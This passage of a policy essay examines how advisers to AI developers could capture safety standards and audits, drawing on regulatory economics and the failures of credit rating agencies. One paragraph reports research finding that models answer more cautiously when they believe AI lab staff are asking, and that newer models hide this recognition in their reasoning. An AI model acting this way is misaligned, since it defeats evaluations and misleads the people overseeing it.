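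Capture also varies in strength. A weakly captured rule does less good than it should but is still better than no rule, while a strongly captured rule leaves the public worse off than if it were scrapped or replaced. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulation, perhaps all of it, is weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. If so, finding an adviser's influence in an AI safety standard would usually be a reason to keep the standard and repair it.

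### Early evidence from AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). They asked experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, which channels the AI industry was using to influence American policy.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, including default standards and measures of harm | 15 |
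| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Releasing or withholding information selectively | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. Some of their concerns resemble the overlap of roles. One worried that auditors were attending the same policy and standards events as the companies. Another said large companies may want the law to codify their existing practices, so that they avoid new costs while competitors have to catch up. No interviewee suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak describes among bank regulators.

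The study records informed opinion from a small, non-random sample. The researchers showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, which may have prompted some answers, and they invited nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews also predate the state laws and company commitments that now create a market for AI audits. They do bear on the first part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, and only preventing harm came up in most interviews. It is hard to show that a rule has moved away from the public interest when experts disagree this much about what that interest is.

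*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the industry's tactics into 27 types and counts 249 instances in 100 news articles. Some types, such as sponsoring events and hyping technology, can be ways of seeking influence but do not show that any rule changed. Two people read each article independently, and in 35 of the 100 they identified no tactic in common until they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues call the work descriptive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs.

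### Six places to bend a standard

A drafter with an interest in the result has at least six places to pursue it. The examples in the table are invented.

| What the drafters decide | Looser, to please clients | Stricter or more complex, to sell audits or shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Exempt the type of model that clients make | Include small developers whose models pose little risk |
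| Choice of tests | Accept a test that clients already pass | Require a test that only the drafter's firm sells |
| Thresholds | Set the pass mark at the clients' current results | Set it where only the richest developers can reach it |
| Evidence accepted | Accept a developer's own summary of its results | Demand long documents that developers will pay an adviser to prepare |
| Who qualifies as an auditor | Let firms audit their own advisory clients | Require experience that only two or three firms have |
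| Frequency of revision | Leave old tests in place for years | Change them so often that developers need constant advice |

Scope and thresholds have already caused disputes in Europe. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening an exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Either change can look like a technical adjustment and can free a company from its duties without altering their text.

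The choice of test is harder for outsiders to judge. Another interviewee complained that companies treat demographic variety in AI-generated text and images as the main measure of ethical AI, although it captures very little of the harm. A developer could score well on such a measure for years while nobody examined more serious problems.

A standard's rules on evidence can matter as much as its pass mark. If a standard accepted small staff surveys like the one METR criticised Anthropic for using, an auditor would have no grounds to object to them.

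A standard can become weaker if it is revised too slowly. Manheim and colleagues point out that an unchanged model can become more dangerous as other technology improves. For example, a model that can write programs but can't help a bioterrorist today might be able to once better software for designing biological agents is available. A client that wants to keep an easy test may only need its adviser to argue for postponing the next review.

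In 2024 Wei and colleagues found that most commentators on regulatory capture in AI had in mind established companies backing strict rules to keep newcomers out. But their own interviewees mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed using regulation against competitors. One of the three thought that regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep competitors out.

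These observations are about developers. Auditors have different interests because they earn money from a complicated standard, which developers must pay to meet. Large developers may not mind the cost much if it hurts smaller rivals more. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples of useful rules that hurt smaller companies more. Established drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine works far more easily than small innovators can, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close.

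Strict rules also attract sincere supporters. The economist Bruce Yandle, whose theory R Street Institute summarises, called coalitions of sincere and self-interested supporters "Bootleggers and Baptists", because bootleggers favoured bans on selling alcohol for profit and Baptists favoured them on principle. An auditor who profits from a strict clause may vote with campaigners who want it for safety, and the campaigners may well be right. The clause is a distortion if it reduces risk too little to justify its cost, which cannot be judged from the auditor's profit alone.

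### When shading an audit pays

Suppose now, contrary to the earlier description, that the people who run Larkfield care only about money. One of its advisory clients is about to fail an audit. Larkfield could shade the result, perhaps by describing a serious fault as a minor one. This pays when:

**fees kept × rise in the chance of keeping them > chance of detection × penalty**

The following numbers are illustrative. Over the next three years, the client's audits are worth $1 million to Larkfield and its advisory work $5 million. The client has a 60% chance of staying with Larkfield if it fails and a 90% chance if it passes. An inspector would detect the shading 5% of the time, and the penalty would be $20 million.

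| | Larkfield only audits the client | Larkfield audits and advises it |
|---|---|---|
| Fees at stake | $1 million | $6 million |
| Rise in the chance of keeping them | 30 points | 30 points |
| Expected gain from shading | $300,000 | $1.8 million |
| Expected penalty | $1 million | $1 million |
| Does shading pay? | No | Yes |

On these numbers, the audit fees alone are too small to make shading profitable for the firm, but the advisory contract makes it profitable. Deterring it would require raising the chance of detection above 9% or the penalty above $36 million. The fees at stake could also be much larger. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that when being first to market is very valuable, what developers can offer a private regulator may outweigh any incentive from the government.

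The calculation assumes that fees are pure profit, that a possible loss of $20 million is no worse than a certain loss of $1 million, and that conscience plays no part. It also assumes a fixed chance of detection. In practice, a small distortion is harder to catch than a large one, so a cautious firm would distort many findings slightly. Finally, it assumes that the auditor chooses deliberately. The influences that Kwak identifies could lead an honest auditor to the same lenient finding without any such calculation, and a larger penalty would then do less to prevent it.

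### Why inspecting audits cannot reveal a weak standard

Suppose instead that Larkfield's auditors are honest but its director has already influenced the standard. To pass, a developer's safeguards must block a minimum share of requests for help with hacking. The best evidence supports a minimum of 99%. The director, whose clients' safeguards block about 93%, persuades the committee to accept 90%.

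Auditors then test ten models. Five block at least 99% of the requests, four block between 90% and 99%, and one blocks 85%, so nine pass and one fails. A public inspector repeats every test, reads every file and finds all ten verdicts correct. Under the stricter threshold, five of the ten would have failed.

An inspector who checks audits can do so correctly and still miss a flaw in the standard. An honest auditor passes a model if its safeguards block at least the share of requests that the standard requires, and the inspector checks that the auditor applied this rule correctly. Neither of them checks whether the evidence supports that threshold. A clean inspection is therefore just as likely when the threshold is far too low as when it is right, so it gives no information about which is the case. Hiring more inspectors or inspecting every audit instead of a sample would not help.

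For a firm that wants to please its clients, the weak threshold is also much safer than dishonest auditing. To pass the four doubtful models under a 99% rule, an auditor would have to distort the results of four audits. If each carries an independent 5% risk of detection, the chance of being caught at least once is about 19%. Under a 90% rule, the auditor can pass all four honestly, and no regulator can punish it for applying the standard correctly.

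This argument assumes that inspectors check audits only against the standard as written. If a law also required them to judge whether the standard was adequate, they could find the fault, but they would need evidence from outside the audit files. They could test the models by a different method, compare the threshold with those in other standards, or read the committee's records to see who proposed 90% and why. Patterns in the audit results would be less useful, because many scores just above 90% would suggest only that developers were aiming for the threshold, which they would also do if the threshold were sound.

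Accidents may expose the problem, but slowly. Suppose each of the four doubtful models has a 3% chance per year of contributing to a serious incident. After three years, the chance that none of them has done so is still about 69%. If an incident does happen, the committee can truthfully reply that no threshold removes all risk.

### Adding reputation and rival drafters

A firm that values its reputation has more to lose from shading an audit. Suppose that Larkfield has other clients worth $30 million, all of whom would leave if an inspector caught it doing so. The penalty rises to $50 million and the expected penalty to $2.5 million, more than the $1.8 million it stands to gain, so shading no longer pays. This deterrent works only if the other clients want a credible audit. Those who want an easy pass might prefer a firm rumoured to be lenient. Concern for their reputations also did not stop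 credit rating agencies from overrating mortgage securities before 2008.

Reputation gives much less protection against a weak standard. Larkfield's audits are accurate, so each one improves its reputation. If the threshold later proves too low, the whole committee shares the blame.

Rival drafters can do more, because they are present when the threshold is chosen and may know enough to object. Suppose both of Larkfield's clients would fail under the 99% rule and each is worth $6 million to the firm. Passing them raises the chance of keeping each by 30 percentage points, so the lenient rule is worth $3.6 million to Larkfield if the committee adopts it. With a 50% chance of persuading the committee, trying is worth $1.8 million. If a well-informed rival cuts that chance to 10%, a bad threshold becomes less likely, but the director is still tempted to propose one, because trying is worth $360,000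 and takes little more than an afternoon of argument.

Rivals oppose a clause more strongly when they have more to lose from it. A competitor will oppose a clause that requires Larkfield's own test, because it would lose business. It has no such reason to oppose a low threshold if its clients would also like to pass. Everyone on the committee might gain from the same lenient clause, while the people the standard protects have no seat. Yue et al. (2013), in *The Failure of Private Regulation*, describe a similar risk in Manhattan banking, arguing that a close-knit elite can take over a private body set up to coordinate a market and use it for its own advantage, which may include keeping others out. A committee of rivals who have worked together for years may therefore offer less protection than its mix of competitors suggests.

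Whole standards could also compete. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes that governments require AI companies to buy regulation from licensed private regulators, which would compete for their business under government supervision. *Both eyes open* argues that a market with many such regulators would be harder to capture than a single public regulator, but it does not model capture or claim to have solved it. Competition for clients can also lower standards. Before the 2008 crisis, according to Kwak, the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American bank regulator funded partly by fees from the institutions it supervised, seemed to court them by promising lax regulation. A government that licensed competing AI regulators would have to judge whether each regulator's rules reduced risk, which it could not learn by checking whether companies had followed them.

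## What is gained when advisers to developers help write standards?

Judging whether a standard reduces risk requires understanding the most advanced AI models, and many of the people who understand them work for developers, advise them or own shares in them. Defenders of their involvement argue that a committee without these people would write worse rules and take longer to do it.

### The case for letting advisers in

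Few people know enough to help write AI safety standards. A White House official told Curi in September 2026 that AI companies have the most expertise. AI companies and safety officials likewise consider developers' employees well suited to evaluation. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies that build it, and that excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. A committee drafting standards has to recruit from the same small group.

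The shortage looks worse given how many skills an audit needs. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team must include every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role that their own team lacks.

Advisers also know which tests work. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, reported that models behave differently depending on whom they believe they are talking to, and tended to answer AI lab employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko that newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. A committee unaware of this might require developers' own staff to run the safety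 tests, which would make the models look safer than they are.

Advisers who have run safety tests can also tell a standards committee how long the tests take and what they cost. Suppose a standard requires developers to find out whether a model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues explain in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that such a test can involve questions from specialists, classified data, special prompting and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Without advice from someone who has run one, the committee could easily demand a test that no developer can finish before release.

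A committee that first has to learn how models work could also finish too late. Brundage and colleagues point out that traditional standards change over years, while AI abilities change within months. If the committee spends its first year learning, it may publish tests for models that developers have already replaced.

The last claim is that evaluators who help draft a rule learn what it is for. Suppose a standard requires ten attempts at each hacking task, because models often fail by chance and then succeed. An evaluator who helped draft it would know to vary the attempts, while one who didn't might repeat the same failed attempt ten times and record a pass. Thurnherr and colleagues support the general point, noting that interpreting a test's results can require detailed knowledge of how its designers developed it.

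### Expertise as a gift to allies

Some of these benefits don't depend on persuading anyone. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) tried to explain why American lobbyists spend most of their effort on politicians who already agree with them. Lobbyists who wanted to buy votes or change minds would do better to concentrate on the undecided. The sums also look too small for bribery. Hall and Deardorff cite one estimate that farm groups won votes on a 1985 farm bill by giving just $180 more during the debate.

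"Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy", by Hall and Deardorff, proposes that lobbying is mainly a subsidy. Legislators care about many issues but have little time and few staff. A lobbyist who shares one of a legislator's goals supplies research, political intelligence and labour, so the legislator can do more about that goal. This shifts the legislator's effort without changing their opinions. The theory fits Nathan Calvin's account of SB 1047, in which Senator Wiener asked outside groups for help. The same thing could happen on a standards committee whose chair already wants a test for biological risks and accepts an adviser's draft.

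On this theory, outside help lets public servants do more of what they already wanted to do. But Hall and Deardorff also see a drawback, because well-funded groups can give more help. If an adviser drafts the clause on hacking and the committee uses the hours it saved to study a neglected risk, everyone may gain. If the committee instead has to put more of its own time into using the draft, it will have less time for risks that no adviser is paid to work on. This can happen without anyone behaving badly, and nobody can point to the clause that the committee would otherwise have written. The theory fits known patterns of lobbying well, though Hall and Deardorff left most of its new predictions untested.

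### How much an interested expert will reveal

Allies may also share a goal but disagree about how to reach it, which gives the better-informed one a reason to mislead the other. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled how much a listener can learn in that situation. An expert knows a fact and sends a message to a decision-maker, who cannot check it before acting. The message affects the two sides only through the decision. Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert will, in effect, reveal only which of several ranges the fact lies in. Under some further assumptions, the advice becomes more informative as the two sides' interests become more alike.

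Suppose a committee must decide how many days developers should test a model before release. The right number is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 80, and only Larkfield's director knows it. The committee wants to choose the right number, but it knows the director wants three days fewer, to spare Larkfield's clients some delay.

If the committee believed exact figures, the director would say 47 days when the truth was 50. The committee would learn to add three days, the director would subtract more, and exact figures would soon be uninformative. But a rough answer can still be honest. Suppose the director says only whether the right number is below 52, between 52 and 72, or above 72, and the committee picks the middle of that range, which is 36, 62 or 76 days. When the right number is 60, the director would like 57. The director tells the truth because honesty leads to a rule of 62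 days, which is closer to 57 than the 36 or 76 days a lie would lead to.

The table shows the most the committee can learn as the director's interests move further from its own. The last column gives the result if the committee instead lets the director choose the number.

| Director wants the test shorter by | What the committee can learn | Average error if it takes advice | Average error if the director decides |
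|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | The exact number | 0 days | 0 days |
| 3 days | Below 52, 52 to 72, or above 72 | 6.2 days | 3 days |
| 6 days | Below 62 or above 62 | 8.7 days | 6 days |
| 18 days | Nothing | 15 days | 18 days |

Once the gap reaches 15 days, the advice is worthless, because the director would give the answer that leads to the shortest test, whether or not it was true.

In the middle two rows, the committee does better by handing the decision to the adviser. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows that this holds more generally, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. This is a serious argument for letting an adviser draft a clause rather than just give evidence about it. It also implies that a committee should be willing to tolerate a larger conflict in its drafters when it knows less about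 AI.

But Dessein's result depends on the decision-maker knowing how biased the expert is. Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) found in *Communication Breakdown* that when the bias is uncertain, it can be better to keep control and ask for advice. AI committees will often be uncertain about the bias, since advisers' contracts are usually confidential. The average error also doesn't show that when the director decides, developers always test for too few days. A committee that fears too little testing much more than too much should hesitate to delegate, even when delegating makes the average error smaller.

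Real experts can often prove what they say, so the model is pessimistic in this respect. Larkfield's director, for example, could show the committee test results that another laboratory could reproduce. Consulting several experts can also help. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, describes a committee that asks two advisers the same question and, if their answers differ, adopts a rule that both dislike. Both may then tell the truth. This works only if the committee would really adopt that rule and the advisers have not agreed on their answers beforehand. The second condition is doubtful for advisers who share clients and attend the same conferences.

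### Do auditors who also advise a client audit it better?

Another argument for the overlap is that advising a company teaches an auditor things that improve the audit. Accountants call this knowledge spillover. Choudhary, Koester and Pawlewicz (2013) describe a debate between those who expect the auditor to understand the client better and those who expect consulting fees to compromise the auditor's independence. Much of the evidence concerns tax advice, because since 2002 American law has barred auditors from selling most other consulting to the companies they audit.

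Researchers usually compare how much tax advice companies buy from their auditors with signs of poor accounts, such as restatements (corrections to figures already published). *Determinants and consequences of auditor‐provided tax services*, a systematic review, concludes that American studies support knowledge spillover but results from other countries are mixed.

American companies that buy tax services from their auditor year after year tend to have fewer restatements, but those that buy one-off tax work tend to have more. Other non-audit work shows no such benefit, even when it recurs. Some research has found no significant link between tax services and misstatements.

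Restatements are also a crude measure, because they are embarrassing and an auditor may try to prevent them even while indulging a client on smaller matters. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes research that looked instead at how accurately companies estimated their income tax expense. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors made larger errors. Consulting may even affect clients that buy very little of it. *The distraction effect of non-audit services on audit quality* found more restatements at audit offices that emphasised non-audit work, including among those clients.

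All of these findings are correlations, and companies choose which services to buy. A company that plans its taxes with the same firm every year may be better run than one that suddenly needs help, and so would have fewer restatements whoever advised it. The evidence makes a modest spillover from long-running tax work plausible, but gives little reason to expect one from advice in general. It also does not measure whether auditors do better work after helping to write the standard.

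An AI evaluator may be able to gain the same knowledge without selling advice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It asks that they have expertise in frontier models and be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. Anthropic chose these evaluators, so it has a stake in its account of what makes a good one. This kind of access removes the consulting fee but not the friendships between evaluators and the developer's staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who runs a consultancy, told Krywko that placing auditors among a developer's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

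### Which benefits need one firm in both roles?

A committee can get most of what advisers know without letting them audit. Advisers can testify about costs, lend staff for a few months, or draft clauses and leave the audits to others. Evidence from pilot tests would be especially useful, because the committee could check it instead of guessing how much to trust the adviser.

Brundage and colleagues suggest similar compromises for audits. A lead auditor should hold no direct shares in the company, while other team members should disclose any they hold. Recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question instead of leading the audit. Brundage and colleagues also propose training academics, including graduate students, as auditors to enlarge the pool. Although they worry about the shortage of experts, they still want strict boundaries between auditing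 and consulting.

Every auditor benefits from knowing a rule's purpose, so it would be wasteful for only the firm that drafted the rule to have that knowledge. Drafters can publish their reasons beside each clause and answer auditors' questions in public. The explanation for the ten hacking attempts would take two sentences, and publishing it would also remove the advantage Larkfield gets from vague wording.

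The single body that Hassabis proposed could act more quickly than separate drafters and auditors. A separate auditor who finds that a test has stopped working has to persuade the drafters, who may be busy or unwilling to admit the mistake. But that second opinion is useful when the drafters are wrong, and a committee could set a deadline for answering such reports.

Governments can also employ their own experts, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute and the United States does at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, studied how nine high-risk fields, including civil aviation and medical software, divide audits between public and private bodies. In the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants, public and private bodies all help develop audit methods, which draws on industry's expertise, but public bodies judge the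 results.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical evaluations of advanced AI, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Under public supervision, private auditors could examine company governance and security and run tests that need only a model's answers. Stein and colleagues base this recommendation on how existing industries arrange their audits. They did not measure which arrangements work best, and assumed that a good arrangement suits the risks and costs of its industry.

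Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to develop the tests themselves:

- **A public institute does the work.** It is independent of developers and can use classified information, but this is expensive and does little to help private evaluators grow.
- **A public institute hires outside experts to work with it.** It gains specialised skills and can supervise the work easily, but has to pay for coordination.
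- **Independent groups receive grants.** They can experiment and repeat one another's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
- **Developers do it.** They have the expertise and can work cheaply, but have an interest in easy tests.

They would give public bodies a larger role where preventing a risk is especially important and private evaluators have other incentives. Not all of this work needs government secrets. Much of the testing for biological risks, for example, is about whether a model can help with ordinary laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and people without a security clearance can write the test questions.

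Hiring outside experts to work with a public institute seems the most promising option for standards. An adviser would share its knowledge under a government contract, and public employees would learn enough to challenge its advice, though the adviser might not tell them everything. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) extended Sobel and Crawford's model and found that an expert may reveal less to a decision-maker who already has some information. Public experts who can run the tests themselves depend less on what the adviser chooses to reveal.

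The main obstacle is staffing. Stein and colleagues roughly estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as nuclear safety and the life sciences do. A government would have to recruit them from the same small group of experts that developers, advisers and private auditors are trying to hire.

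## What do the failures of credit rating agencies show?

Credit rating agencies are private companies that grade debts by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three largest (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) wrote their own grading criteria, told banks how their securities compared with those criteria, and then graded the securities for a fee. American law relied on the grades. The agencies combined much the same roles as Larkfield. There is also far more evidence about them than about AI auditors, because anyone can compare a grade with whether the borrower later repaid.

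### How private grades became a public standard

The usual scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, through AA, A and BBB down to C, with D for debt already in default. Plus and minus signs divide most grades into steps called notches. Debt rated BBB- or higher is "investment grade", and traders call anything lower "junk".

John Moody published the first ratings in 1909 and sold them to investors in a printed volume. No law required anyone to use them. Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024) found in *The Value of Ratings* that the ratings still changed bond yields, so investors seem to have learned something from them.

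For decades, investors paid the credit rating agencies. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. A common explanation is that photocopiers had made it easy to share a rating without paying for it. Under this "issuer-pays" model, the company that wants a high rating chooses and pays the agency that rates its bonds.

Meanwhile, regulators were giving ratings legal weight. In 1936 they barred American banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against a bond if it had high enough ratings from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", a status it gave to the three large agencies. Other regulators then used the label in rules for banks, insurers, pension funds and money market funds.

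The agencies, not these rules, defined what made a bond worth a AAA or a BBB, so their private criteria worked as a public standard. Moody's could change which bonds a pension fund was allowed to buy by changing a formula, without a public consultation or a vote. In 2006 Congress made approved agencies register with the SEC and manage their conflicts of interest, but it also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them.

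### How the agencies helped design what they rated

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank buys thousands of home loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. It divides the claims into slices, called tranches, that absorb losses in a fixed order. Suppose the loans are worth $1 billion and the junior tranches take the first $200 million of losses. Investors in the remaining $800 million, the senior tranche, lose money only if losses exceed $200 million. If an agency rates the senior tranche AAA, the bank can sell it at a low interest rate, so the bank wants it to be as large as possible.

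Its size depended largely on the agency's model, and the two sides typically settled it by going back and forth:

1. The bank sent the agency details of the loans and a proposed set of tranches.
2. The agency's analysts estimated how much the pool would lose in a severe downturn, which determined how large the AAA tranche could be.
3. The bank replaced some loans, bought insurance or resized the tranches, and asked again.
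4. Once the figures fitted, a committee at the agency voted on the ratings.

Suppose the first estimate is a loss of 22%, which limits the AAA tranche to $780 million. If the bank lowers the estimate to 20% by swapping some loans for others that the model scores as safer, the tranche grows by $20 million. Investors are no worse off if the new loans really are safer. But the bank does best by finding loans that are safer only according to the model. If the model includes borrowers' credit scores but not whether anyone checked their incomes, the bank can choose loans to people with good scores and unverified incomes.

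The agencies published their criteria and let banks use versions of their models. This openness helped investors understand the ratings, but it also let a bank try out many pools and submit whichever only just passed. AI developers could similarly adjust a model until it passes a published safety test without making it much safer in other ways.

Banks also pooled riskier tranches from many mortgage deals into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies rated large parts of those AAA as well.

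For a separate fee, rating agencies would tell a company what rating it would receive if it took over a rival or bought back its shares. S&P had offered this service since 1997 and Moody's since 2000. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) quotes Fitch's chief executive as saying in 2001 that the firm had considered the service and seen the potential conflicts. Once an agency had guaranteed a company a AAA, he said, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began selling a similar service in 2002. In 2003 the SEC raised the same worry about agencies reviewing their own advice, and noted that the analysts who produced the ratings also carried out these assessments.

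### Evidence that ratings were too high

In July 2007 Moody's and S&P began downgrading mortgage securities, first by the hundreds and then by the thousands. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a staff report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the agencies eventually cut the vast majority of their AAA ratings on these securities to junk. The staff wrote that the mass downgrades, perhaps more than any other single event, were "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis".

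The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations led a two-year bipartisan investigation that drew on the agencies' internal documents. It blamed the agencies' failures on their drive for market share, pressure from investment banks, inaccurate models, and too few resources for rating securities and monitoring them afterwards. Internal documents are good evidence that the pressure existed but weaker evidence of how much it raised ratings, since an analyst can complain about a client's demands and still refuse them.

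Griffin and Tang found that AAA tranches of CDOs were often larger than a rating agency's own analysis supported. The working paper version of *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* covers 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007 and reports that their AAA tranches were on average 12.1% larger than a leading agency's main model implied. At that average, if the model supported a $500 million AAA tranche, the actual tranche would be about $560 million.

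Griffin and Tang (2012) found that the likely legitimate reasons for analysts' adjustments, such as information that the model left out, explained little of the pattern. CDOs for which the model allowed only a small AAA tranche received the largest adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. The model's output predicted a CDO's performance better than the final ratings did, so the analysts' judgement apparently made the ratings worse.

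Competition may explain some of the adjustments. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that S&P and Moody's often made considerably different assumptions about a CDO but approved AAA tranches of the same size. Each agency approved a larger AAA tranche than its own model supported when the other's model was more lenient. AAA tranches rated by both agencies were also more likely to default than those rated by only one, so a second rating gave investors no extra protection.

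Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) studied competition in ordinary corporate bonds, where the models were simpler. They measured competition by Fitch's market share, which had grown more in some industries than in others. As Fitch's share rose, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. This suggests that increasing the number of AI auditors may not raise standards by itself.

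The switch to issuer-pays allows a more direct test. From 1970 to 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and the two often rated the same bonds. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's during those years. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a stronger conflict of interest, meaning those that would bring in higher fees or were of lower quality.

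But higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same change and found that once issuers paid the agencies, they became relatively better at predicting default and predicted it sooner. Issuers may have shared more information with an agency they had hired, or the fees may have paid for better research. Together, the two findings suggest that issuer payment raised ratings, but they do not show how much of the rise was unjustified.

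### When the rater also sells advice

Baghai and Becker's study of Indian rating agencies offers the closest parallel to an AI auditor that advises its clients. In 2010 regulators made the agencies disclose which of the companies they rated also bought other services from them, such as risk management or consulting. Baghai and Becker matched these disclosures to the ratings of 7,083 companies between 2010 and 2015. During that period, 473 of the companies bought other services from an agency that rated them.

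Companies that bought advice had ratings about three notches higher than others in the same industry, but this comparison is misleading because strong companies buy more advice. In Baghai and Becker's data, about 31% of AAA ratings went to companies that had bought other services, compared with less than 1% of ratings below investment grade. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that two or more agencies gave the same company in the same year, so that differences in strength between companies would not affect the result.

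The gap shrank to 0.3 notches, but an agency that sold a company other services still rated it higher than an agency that did not. The difference grew with the amount the company paid, and it was especially large near thresholds such as BBB-, where one notch can decide whether an investor may buy the debt. The payments were often small, with half below about 520,000 rupees (roughly $10,000) a year.

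Companies that bought advice from the agency rating them defaulted more often within the following year than other companies with the same rating, and the difference again grew with the amount paid. If the agencies had rated these clients higher because they knew them better, the clients should have defaulted no more often than the others. This result makes it hard to explain the higher ratings as the knowledge spillover that some auditors claim.

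The same pattern would also appear if companies preferred to buy advice from whichever agency already overrated them, even if the fees never influenced an analyst. The estimate also depends on a small group, since only about half of the roughly 1,200 cases of paid advice involved a company with more than one rater. Other evidence is mixed. Baghai and Becker cite an American study that found no clear link between the fees issuers paid and their ratings, although its sample was small and its margin of error wide.

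The Indian agencies sell advice through separate subsidiaries and say they have no such conflict because firewalls separate these from their rating business. Baghai and Becker found the higher ratings despite those firewalls and in years when the agencies had to disclose the relationships. Disclosure may have reduced the problem before the study began, but it did not remove it. An AI audit firm that proposes to keep its consultants in a separate company should therefore have to show that the separation works.

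### Bad models and eager buyers

Conflicts of interest were only one cause of the failure. The agencies' models also underestimated how likely mortgages across the United States were to default at the same time, and this error could have produced many unjustified AAA ratings even if every analyst had been impartial.

Suppose a CDO holds five bonds, each with a 10% chance of defaulting, and its top tranche loses money only if all five default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is 1 in 100,000. If all five bonds depend on the same housing market and always fail together, the chance is 1 in 10. An honest analyst who wrongly assumed independence would have called the tranche extremely safe.

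Many buyers also wanted high ratings, whether or not they were accurate. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that laws requiring banks, insurers and others to hold highly rated assets had pressured agencies to inflate ratings. A fund manager who could buy only AAA securities but wanted a better return than government bonds offered had little reason to object to a generous AAA rating.

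Charging investors instead of issuers might not have made ratings accurate. In *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, Lucas (2023) accepts that issuers shop for the highest rating and that agencies inflate ratings to win their business, but argues that removing this incentive would not be enough. Investors also have interests in how bonds are rated. Some want a higher rating for a bond they already own, while others want a lower rating for a bond they are about to buy, so that it pays them more.

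The evidence supports both explanations. Faulty models could account for a very large part of the losses, and the adjustments that Griffin and Tang documented added to the models' errors. The two causes may also have reinforced each other, because an agency that corrected its model before its rivals would have lost business to them. The faulty models are the more worrying precedent for AI standards, because an inspector who checked only whether analysts had followed them would have approved many of the ratings that later failed.

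### What the reforms changed

SEC Rule 17g-5 bans some conflicts outright. Since 2009, an agency may not rate a security if it advised the issuer or the bank on the security's design. The rule also bars an agency from rating a client that solicited the rating and provided 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year, and it bars analysts from rating companies whose shares they own. In 2014, the SEC also banned ratings by anyone who takes part in sales or is influenced by them.

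The ban on rating one's own advice has a large gap, because analysts may still explain how they reached a provisional result and the bank may change the deal in response. An analyst who says "replace these loans" is giving advice, while one who says "these loans raise our estimated loss to 22%" is probably just giving feedback, but the bank will do much the same thing in either case. The SEC knew this when it wrote the rule, and decided that restricting the flow of information would make rating more opaque. Baghai and Becker doubt that the rule changes much in practice. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* contrasts the rule with the American limits on auditors' consulting. The rule is much narrower, because a rating agency may still sell a client other services.

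An AI auditor would face the same difficulty. Developers need to know why they failed a test, and a detailed explanation often contains most of the solution. A workable rule could allow the auditor to describe the fault but require the developer or a separate adviser to design the fix.

Congress also tried to reduce the legal importance of ratings through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. Congress had the SEC study a plan to assign raters centrally, but the SEC did not adopt one.

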